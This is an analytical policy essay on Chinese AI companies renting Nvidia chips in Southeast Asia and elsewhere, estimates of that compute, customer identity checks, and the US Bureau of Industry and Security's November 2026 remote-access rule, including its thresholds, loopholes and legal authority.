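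A foreign provider can also offer many connected chips in one place, with the support from Nvidia that smuggled chips lack. Companies with users outside China want chips near those users, so they would have a reason to rent abroad even if chips were plentiful at home. Finally, a company that rents in Malaysia doesn't need Beijing's permission to import chips.

Renting chips has drawbacks. Someone else owns them, other customers may share them, and the renter depends on the provider's construction schedule. Moving training data abroad can also be difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, built models there on Nvidia chips and planned to carry the models home (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report.

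### The deals

The best-documented case is the rental of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. The Wall Street Journal reported it in November 2025 in *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules to Access Nvidia's Top Chips*, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the same chain of sales. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat before Indosat bought the racks. The servers were in place in Jakarta by October 2025. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls, and lawyers considered the deal legal.

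Aivres is also part of a much larger reported deal. *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Tanna and Christy, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, or roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Aolani would buy them from Aivres, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance planned to use the chips for research and development outside China and to serve customers around the world.

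However, ByteDance seems to rent its foreign chips mainly from an American company, Oracle. Gardizy, in *China's Nvidia Loophole*, reported that ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States, where the export rules did not apply, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other providers. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, write that Oracle's business with ByteDance turned Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, into the world's second-largest AI hub.

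Alibaba, too, has trained its latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *MegaSpeed* (Nanos, Nishball and Patel) names Alibaba as the main customer of Megaspeed, the provider under investigation for smuggling. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund, backed by smaller investors, that lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data center. One backer, who put in $5 million, recalled the pitch that "we should move fast before the rules tighten up."

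Moonshot was later in talks with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (November 2026). It mainly wanted the chips for serving users but also asked about capacity for training.

The deals differ greatly in what they make possible. If one counts each Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s and assumes the same 40% utilisation as before, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take this long on each cluster:

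| Renter and place | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 83,000 | 5 weeks |
| Tencent, through Datasection | 15,000 | 34,500 | 12 weeks |
| Moonshot, Europe (in talks) | 8,000 | 18,400 | 5 months |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | 5,300 | 18 months |
| Moonshot, Qingyang (disputed) | 256 | 590 | over 13 years |

Tencent's row assumes that it gets all 15,000 chips in a single cluster, which is generous.

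Latency, the delay before data arrives from far away, doesn't seem to prevent companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate says it probably does. During training, the chips exchange data with one another inside the data center, and engineers in Beijing only need to start the job and watch it. Moving the training data abroad is harder because China restricts exports of user data, but the hard drives suggest that companies can manage that too. The real limit is that rented chips are spread over many sites and providers, so the total is a poor guide to the largest run that any one company could do.

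### Kimi K3 and the review of August 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and scored close to the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on benchmarks. A senior White House official soon alleged that Moonshot had acquired top Nvidia chips illegally and had also used such chips remotely through an unnamed person in Thailand. A few days later, the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing how Chinese AI companies access Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

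The accusation covers two acts that the law treated differently. If Moonshot used restricted chips that were brought into China without a licence, someone broke the law, but if it only used chips in Thailand over a network, probably nobody did. It is unclear how much either contributed to Kimi K3. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found fingerprints of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, but technical evidence can't easily settle the question because a Blackwell chip does the same arithmetic in Thailand as in Qingyang.

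BIS set out to list the countries with black markets that send restricted chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work. It also set out to list the countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely, an odd subject for an enforcement office because remote use was legal. It was unclear whether BIS could act on the second list, since its powers developed around the movement of physical goods. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, but the Senate had not. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

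The review also shows that US officials were still working out in which countries Chinese companies were renting restricted chips, although the companies had been doing so for more than three years.

### Between 670,000 and 9 million

In May 2026, King estimated the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Because the range was so wide, her main conclusion was that nobody knows the total.

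The upper figure comes from subtraction:

1. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025, counting Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips.
2. Taking out sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave hold much of this, and the rest is in a category of other buyers.
3. Taking out the compute that cloud companies set aside for US frontier labs leaves about 11 million.
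4. Sorting through the other buyers, some of whom don't rent out chips, brings the total to about 9 million.

Customers other than US frontier labs could rent roughly 9 million chips, but this figure is useful only as a ceiling on the number that Chinese companies rent. They could be using all 9 million only if there were no other customers, such as banks, universities or European start-ups, and if the cloud companies used none themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that the cloud companies rent out only part of their compute. At the price that Tencent's contract implies, renting all 9 million chips would cost about $100 billion a year, which would be hard to hide in the accounts of public companies.

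King calculated the lower figure by adding up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported. She thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000 if those reports are accurate. At the same price, that would cost about $8 billion a year.

ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigns each known project a range of possible sizes, then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered projects. The biggest uncertainty is the size of the cluster that ByteDance uses at Oracle's site in Johor. INF Tech's range is narrow because reporters had the exact count.

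The two estimates support each other less than it seems, because both depend on much the same press reports. Those reports can lead to undercounts by missing secret deals, and to overcounts by describing planned chips as if they were installed. When the news of ByteDance's 36,000 chips came out, an Aolani spokesman said the company was operating about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the planned amount. King's "lower bound" is a count of reported deals, not a proven minimum, and ChinaTalk's range starts below it. The three largest deals in the table with named providers (ByteDance's with Aolani, Tencent's and INF Tech's) total only about 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of King's figure, so most of it must come from larger or less well documented arrangements such as Oracle's.

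A more plausible range is therefore about 600,000 to 1.8 million, though the upper end is very uncertain. There were 1.8 to 2 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2025. King's 670,000 would add about a third to that stock, and ChinaTalk's median would add more than half. King says renting could add over 60%, but seems to assume a smaller domestic stock of about 1.1 million.

Better guesses about press reports won't narrow the range of estimates much. The cloud providers know how much compute Chinese companies rent from them, because they bill for it. Aqib Zakaria asked all four major American providers what percentage of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. As far as King is aware, they don't tell the US government either.

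### What a check on identity would have changed

Almost none of these companies hid their identity, so a provider that asked for incorporation papers would have received them. INF Tech signed its contract in its own name. Indosat's chief executive said that every foreign customer, American or Chinese, is subject to the same regulation, and that Indosat supports those that comply. The Carnegie Endowment calls such arrangements "not clandestine or illicit".

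If Indosat had applied the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, it would have identified INF Tech, a Shanghai company, and its founder, Qi Yuan, an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. Fudan representatives reportedly sat in on the negotiations. Neither INF Tech nor Fudan was on the Entity List, so a check against official lists would have found no match. Qi's post might have fitted the high-risk profile, which covers managers with positions at research institutions in a country of concern. Indosat would then have sent a report to the government, but it would not have had to refuse the customer. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Indosat might not have run the check at all, because the cluster would need a year and a half to reach that total.

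Identification would have mattered more for customers that the United States had already singled out. iFlytek was on a blacklist when it rented its A100s. The Carnegie Endowment also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. A provider required to refuse listed companies would have had to know which of its customers were listed. For Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, a check would mainly have produced the missing number.

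This openness is weak evidence about what would happen under a ban, however, because legal customers have no reason to lie. The disputed Qingyang deal gives some indication of what happens when the chips themselves are contraband. According to the documents, the servers belonged to Lingmeixin, which had bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Lingmeixin's website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. In Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024), Tim Fist of CNAS warned that a customer rich enough to pay for a frontier training run can also pay for false identification and shell companies.

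### How much the companies depend on renting

The companies' openness could also be a sign of dependence. They signed long contracts under their own names for chips that a foreign government could take away, presumably because they had nothing as good at home. Much of the compute in Southeast Asia is reserved for Chinese customers for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Replacing the compute that Chinese AI companies rent abroad would be difficult. ChinaTalk's median estimate of that compute, 1.03 million H100-equivalents, is more than Huawei's expected output for all of 2026. ByteDance's Malaysian project alone equals over 9% of that output, and Huawei's chips already have buyers.

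In November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Chinese AI companies feared that Washington would restrict remote access to Nvidia chips abroad. According to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed securing Nvidia capacity abroad, others contacted data-center operators about reserving it, and smaller labs considered approaching providers in Southeast Asia. The report relies on three unnamed people, but the companies would have little reason to rush if domestic chips were an adequate substitute.

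Nvidia was already tightening supply by telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A provider has to know which of its customers are Chinese to comply, so the quota is a kind of private KYC rule. The rule is loose, because a provider could keep all its Chinese customers and find more customers elsewhere. After the US government introduced its licence requirement later that month, sellers of Nvidia chips went further and refused to supply smaller cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

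The chips that Chinese companies rent to train models matter more to Washington than the ones they rent to serve users. If ByteDance lost the chips that serve its users in Brazil or Indonesia, it would lose revenue, but China's best models wouldn't get worse. Losing a training cluster would hurt a lab more. It is hard to say how much a cut-off would slow Chinese AI development, because the same cluster can both train models and serve users, and published reports rarely give the share used for each.

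### The case for leaving access open but watched

A restriction would use up this leverage, which some analysts wanted to keep in reserve. Fist argued that where Chinese customers could switch to foreign providers anyway, it might be better for the United States to "retain observability and leverage" than to cut them off. Heim and Egan had preferred the same course in 2023. The United States can't cut off a lab that runs on Huawei chips in China. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, asked in the same article whether it would be better for American competitiveness if Chinese firms relied on Western models and Nvidia chips in the cloud instead of Huawei's. Nvidia makes a commercial version of the argument, that selling widely helps the United States keep its lead.

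The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to extend identity checks to their foreign resellers' customers and to report within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large model with dangerous capabilities. More than two years later, it had not taken effect, and Zakaria was still calling on the government to implement it. Even if adopted, it would have covered only part of the market. Oracle is American, but Indosat is Indonesian, Datasection is Japanese and Aolani is Southeast Asian, and none of these three is obviously a reseller of a US cloud. For those companies, Zakaria suggests a way to make Nvidia tell the government who uses its chips, which would work better provided that Nvidia can find out who the users are.

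Rented chips currently add mostly to what China has, because memory limits Huawei's production and Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. The argument about reliance would be stronger if Huawei lacked customers, since every lab that rented Nvidia chips in Johor would then leave it with less money and less reason to improve. It would also become stronger if Huawei solved its memory problem. The argument is stronger over the long run too, because developers who keep working with Nvidia's software have less reason to learn Huawei's.

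Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at CNAS, by contrast called for closing off remote access, in a piece summarised in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (August 2026). Her recommendations included KYC for cloud providers. Both sides therefore support KYC checks, but they disagree about what a provider should do when a customer truthfully says it is Chinese.

Time favours Nie's side, because a customer that loses access after a training run can keep the finished model.

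## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule intended to block Chinese companies from renting compute in orders above a certain size. The rule took effect on November 19, before the public could comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the details.

No earlier US measure in force had combined customer checks with a worldwide restriction on rented compute. The closest was the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, in which BIS made "rigorous" KYC procedures a licence condition, but only for buyers of those chips. President Biden's AI diffusion rule had worldwide scope, but the government never enforced it, and the new rule formally repeals it.

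The change removes an oddity in the older rules, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary but let anyone rent it the same chips. BIS had confirmed the restriction on sales as recently as May 31, 2026, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the new rule, calls the control on renting a "logical extension" of the control on buying. (The text has "SI", for super intelligence, wherever one would expect "AI", because of an executive order. The meaning is the same.)

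### Who needs a licence

Responsibility for getting the licence lies with whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from a third country or transfers them within one, not with the Chinese customer. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that will give a significant volume of computing power to an entity headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. Group D:5 covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers entities based elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places.

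INF Tech's rental in Jakarta shows how this would work. The server maker Aivres found INF Tech as a tenant before selling the 32 racks to Indosat, so under the new rule Aivres would have needed a licence to ship them. If Indosat had instead bought the racks for Indonesian customers and signed up INF Tech a year later, Indosat would have needed the licence, even though the chips would have stayed in the same building. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, whether or not they took part in the original sale.

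US export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. The government can infer knowledge from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who the tenants will be. But a seller who asks properly and gets convincing false answers may well lack knowledge, in which case it has not broken this part of the rule.

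US export rules often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American content (the *de minimis* provision). Morrison Foerster says exporters can't use this provision to ship the chips inside a foreign product if they know, at any point in the supply chain, that the chips will end up in a prohibited use.

### What the provider has to find out

BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers and to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. Much of this resembles the scheme Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, but they would have refused only organisations on an official list. Under the new rule, the location of the customer's headquarters is enough to require a licence.

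For a provider in Jakarta, compliance would probably mean finding out where each large customer has its headquarters, identifying its ultimate parent, asking whether it sublets, and adding up the chips that customers from listed countries can use. The provider also has to keep checking. If a Chinese company bought a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s, the start-up's contract would then need a licence, perhaps without the provider knowing about the purchase.

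The rule covers "direct or indirect" access and compute supplied "to or for" a listed-country entity, so a Chinese lab can't avoid it by renting through a Thai reseller. It also seems to cover a non-Chinese contractor who trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

Companies that have moved their headquarters out of China are harder to classify. For example, a start-up's Chinese founders might move its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore and own the shares themselves, leaving it with no parent company in China. The provider's due diligence should identify the founders, but their nationality would not meet the basic licence test, which depends on headquarters and parent companies. BIS might still decide that the real headquarters is in Shanghai. Such unclear cases could become common, since moving a head office is legal and costs much less than a training cluster.

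BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could benefit more than almost any other company.

The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is what a provider has most trouble verifying. Chips that rank videos can also train language models. A company that runs a recommender system and needs 10,000 chips could use some of them for other work, even if it had told the provider the truth about its name, owners and main business. Network traffic might reveal the other work, but only if the provider monitored it.

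### What fits under 12 million TPP

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million TPP. Because TPP includes the bit length, one divides by 16 to get the speed on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

That is the speed of about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The B200s would fill between four and five racks of the kind that Indosat bought. With the same 40% utilisation and 90 days as in the earlier examples, the customer gets

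7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or roughly a fortieth of 10^26. At $5 per H100-hour, the bill would be about $8 million.

One can estimate which models this could produce by using the standard approximation that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI and Meta published their own totals for the other two models in the table.

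| Training run | FLOP | Time at exactly 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| Reporting threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | Over 10 years |

So a Chinese lab could still, without anyone needing a licence, rent enough compute to repeat the final training run of the model behind DeepSeek's breakthrough, though one such cluster would not be enough to train anything near the 2026 frontier from scratch.

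The threshold also allows more computation than the table shows if a developer can train with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic has the same TPP at either precision, so using 8-bit numbers makes possible up to twice as many operations under the same limit. That would raise the 90-day total to at most 4.7 × 10^24 operations. But a lab that stays under the threshold also has to fit in the experiments it runs before the final training run.

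Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. Further training of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on 10 billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about four hours on a cluster at the threshold of 760 H100s. The same cluster could run several hundred copies of such a model at once. The rule therefore does little to prevent any danger from modifying or using models that are already public.

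### Splitting an order

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings.

A customer could still try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, which might not know about one another. Together, the chips would supply about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, ten times what one site can offer under the limit. The customer would have to run separate jobs at each site or use new methods for training one model across several sites. It is unclear whether sites linked through the customer's own software would count as "linked data centers".

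The rule also leaves some doubt about whose use counts toward the threshold. Its background section refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while its summary refers to "companies". If 100 small Chinese firms each rented eight H100s in the same data center, their combined use would slightly exceed the threshold, but each firm would use only about 1% of it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves customers from listed countries, which suggests that the rule could at least be read as counting combined use. The law firm names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comments.

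### Which actors the rule covers

All the large deals by Chinese companies described above exceed the threshold by a wide margin:

| Renter and place | Blackwell chips | Times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 108 |
| Tencent, through Datasection | 15,000 | 45 |
| Moonshot, Europe (in talks) | 8,000 | 24 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | 7 |
| Moonshot, Qingyang (disputed) | 256 | 0.8 |

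The Qingyang servers are in China, so their size hardly matters under this rule. Moving them there without a licence would have been illegal anyway.

Under a second requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS gets monthly reports. This exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so Oracle could ship chips to its site in Johor without that licence, but would still need one if it knew that ByteDance would use more than 12 million TPP of them.

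The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because it controls only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. There is some logic to forbidding ByteDance a cluster in Johor while allowing it one in Texas, strange as it seems, because US authorities can inspect or shut down a site in Texas much more easily.

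The rule doesn't cover chips inside China, which are the ones the Chinese army and ministries mostly use. Whether it would cover a ministry that rented chips abroad is unclear. BIS describes the main licence requirement as covering an "entity headquartered in" China, which arguably includes a ministry, but the next sentences, on data centers that take on new customers later, again refer to "companies", which a ministry is not. The broader reading fits the purpose better, since BIS justifies the rule by the danger of military and intelligence uses, and it would be perverse to restrict TikTok's owner but not the army. Other parts of the export rules restrict supplies to military users in any case. Still, a foreign provider that wanted to serve a state research institute would have some room to argue that the rule doesn't cover the institute.

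This control does not cover a group based outside the listed countries, however dangerous the group is. A criminal gang in Romania could rent 10,000 H100s without triggering it, provided that no company in a listed country was the gang's parent or used the chips. An armed group based in a Country Group D:5 country, such as Libya or Somalia, might count as a listed-country entity, but the control would affect the group only if it wanted to rent more than 760 H100s.

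### Ninety days for existing customers

A data center that was already supplying a significant volume of compute to listed-country customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. A separate provision gave some chips already in transit until December 21, 2026 to arrive.

If Tencent had all 15,000 of Datasection's Blackwell chips in one place and working from the first of the 90 days, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run about five days before the deadline and copy the model to China. Labs with smaller clusters would have to choose between finishing a smaller model and moving a partly trained one.

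BIS said that data centers that carry on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is odd because it puts the operator's next order of chips at risk but doesn't directly threaten a fine for the compute it is supplying now. A provider that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation has a lot to lose, but one that has filled its building and signed a five-year lease with a Chinese tenant may decide to keep the tenant. BIS could then put that provider on the Entity List, which would also make spare parts hard to get.

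Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could let a Chinese company keep using a cluster on condition that the provider reports how the company uses it. That would be close to Heim and Egan's 2023 preference for watching first. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the rule will work as a ban. In the rule's first two weeks, there was no record of decisions to show which approach BIS would take.

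### The first weeks

Suppliers had begun to limit Chinese business before the rule. On November 3, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to cap Chinese business at 49%. The cap applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff conveyed it verbally, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. Udinmwen quotes a reaction that the cap "will definitely hurt business".

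Nvidia's condition was much weaker than the rule that followed. If revenue is proportional to chips, a provider with 15,000 Blackwell chips could have rented about 7,350 of them to Chinese companies, 22 times the government's threshold. The condition was also unwritten, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

Suppliers went well beyond what the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its AI server manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Data-center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks paused loans for related projects. A Bloomberg headline on November 25, carried by SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026),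 described the same freeze.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the $3 per chip-hour that Tencent's contract implies, that would pay for about 160,000 Blackwell chips for three years, equivalent to 370,000 H100s, or over half of the 670,000 that King counted in reported rentals by Chinese companies. The comparison probably overstates the loss to China, because some of the $12.58 billion may have come from non-Chinese customers with data centers in Malaysia, and delayed deals can still go ahead once licensed.

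These early effects are also weak evidence about customer checks themselves. Nvidia can stop shipping to Malaysia without knowing who the tenants are, and much of the freeze looks like a response to the five-country requirement. Operators are trying to get rid of chips they had bought for Chinese tenants, which is better evidence that the customer rule is having an effect. Even that may be temporary, since companies often pause business while their lawyers read a new rule.

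SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run finished models abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The rule covers both activities, but a company can serve users from many small clusters, while a large training run normally needs a single big cluster. Heim and Egan predicted a similar shift in 2023.

The swap would probably work only on a limited scale. A company that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents abroad without a licence would need more than 130 unlinked sites, each just below the threshold. It couldn't balance workloads across them in the normal way, because doing so is part of what makes data centers count as linked. Some sellers also now refuse to supply small clouds that have any Chinese tenants, even below the threshold. Chinese labs would probably have to do more of both kinds of work at home, with chips that are already scarce, or turn to smugglers.

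Beijing's position is somewhat awkward. When journalists asked about Nvidia's 51% condition two weeks before the rule, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the report and hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment". Yet China banned foreign AI chips from its own state-funded data centers in late 2025 and held up imports of the H200 in 2026. A rule that pushes Chinese labs off Nvidia chips in Malaysia hurts those labs, but it also brings Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers the customers Beijing wanted them to have.

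### Does BIS have the authority?

The main legal objection to the rule rests on BIS's own earlier guidance. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. On this view, only a service crosses the border, while the chip stays where it is. Companies signed leases worth billions of dollars on that understanding.

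The new rule can be defended as a control on the chip, not the service. BIS has long required licences for goods that the exporter knows will go to a forbidden use, and on this argument a data center full of Chinese tenants is another such use. The argument works well for new shipments, because nobody disputes that BIS can attach conditions when Nvidia exports a physical chip to Malaysia. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

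The argument is weaker when the chips are already in place. US export rules define a transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so BIS can say that signing a Chinese tenant is a transfer even if the chips don't move. But if selling computing capacity was not an export in 2009, it is unclear why the same sale should now count as a transfer of the hardware. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese users "contestable". Because of those claims, an operator could face questions about a deal that its lawyers had cleared under BIS's published opinions.

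A court may never settle this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS operates, exempts the agency's export-control decisions from most of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face. A company could still argue that BIS had acted entirely outside the statute, but a cloud provider that needs BIS licences to get its next chips has good reason not to sue the agency.

The rule's origins are unusual too. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to Stan's article on the rule, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This doesn't make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it, but BIS has to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted and that switches rather loosely between "company" and "entity".

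### Enforcement outside the United States

BIS has to enforce the rule mostly in data centers that it doesn't regulate, in countries whose laws allow the rentals. In August 2026 its enforcement staff were still listing the countries where Chinese companies used restricted chips remotely. BIS can't simply demand billing records from a provider in Malaysia as it could from a company in Virginia.

The US government has other ways to apply pressure. It warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. Governments that want American chips for their own companies have reason to cooperate. The threat is less credible against a close partner like Singapore, through which much legitimate trade passes, than against a single small cloud company.

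Disguised customers are the harder problem. Indosat and INF Tech signed openly because their deal was legal. Under the new rule, a Chinese lab that wants 2,000 chips has a reason to appear as a Singaporean company with local directors, and the provider has a reason to believe it. The rule's definition of knowledge helps against a provider that ignores obvious signs, such as a new company with no products that orders $100 million of compute and logs in from Shanghai, but much less against a well-prepared front company. The largest labs may still find it difficult to hide, because a front company would have to explain an order dozens of times the threshold to the provider, its bank and now its chip supplier.

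### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove the doubt about BIS's authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 law to let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. BIS would then no longer have to treat a new tenant as a transfer of hardware, and could in principle regulate a foreign company's use of chips located in the United States.

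The bill was still waiting for the Senate on December 4, 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among legislation "on the way". Opponents of the November rule can argue from the bill that Congress would not need to grant BIS this power if BIS already had it. Supporters can answer that legislatures often confirm an existing power to settle disputes about it.

The Act would give BIS the power to restrict rentals but would not itself forbid any, and a later administration could write looser rules or none. The November rule is even easier to undo, since the administration that issued it can withdraw it without Congress. The AI diffusion rule lasted four months, far less than the leases of many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia. A provider might reasonably keep its Chinese tenant's contract and wait for the November rule to be withdrawn.

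## Government hackers and sanctioned states that rent foreign servers

China's government has enough AI chips to do without foreign providers, but hackers working for it have still rented servers in the United States to make their traffic look American, which chips in China can't do. A company that watches its network for intruders is more likely to notice traffic from Chengdu than traffic from a data center in Virginia.

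States do not always bypass the cloud, but the servers their hackers rent are very small. A virtual private server is a share of an ordinary machine. It can cost a few dollars a month and usually has no AI chip. The thresholds in Egan and Heim's scheme and the November 2026 rule are far too high to cover such a customer. Only a check on nearly every foreign customer, like the one the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would reach these hackers.

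### Why hackers want an American address

In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that a group it called Hafnium had been breaking into Exchange, software that many organisations use to run their own email. The hackers used flaws in the software to pass as authorised users, then took control of the email servers remotely and stole data. Microsoft said the group was based in China but worked from leased virtual private servers in the United States, which helped it avoid detection, according to Fortune (2021).

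American law makes rented servers in the United States more useful to foreign spies. The National Security Agency (NSA) may collect intelligence only abroad, and watching a server inside the country generally requires a warrant (Michigan Public, 2021). Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, told a Senate committee in 2021 that foreign hackers could set up in the United States, do their work and take everything down before a court issued a warrant (CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says*). He complained of this "blind spot" throughout the hearing but did not ask for more power to track foreign hackers on domestic networks (The Record, 2021). Customer checks would give investigators some of the missing information without letting the NSA watch Americans.

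Hackers can also get an American address without renting a server. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF doubts that customer checks would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who prepared to disrupt American infrastructure. The group used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years. It also hid behind hijacked routers. Two days after the Commerce Department published its proposal, the Justice Department announced that it had removed the group's software from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. The routers belonged to real Americans, so an identity check on the owners would have found nothing wrong.

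### From Executive Order 13984 to the proposed rule

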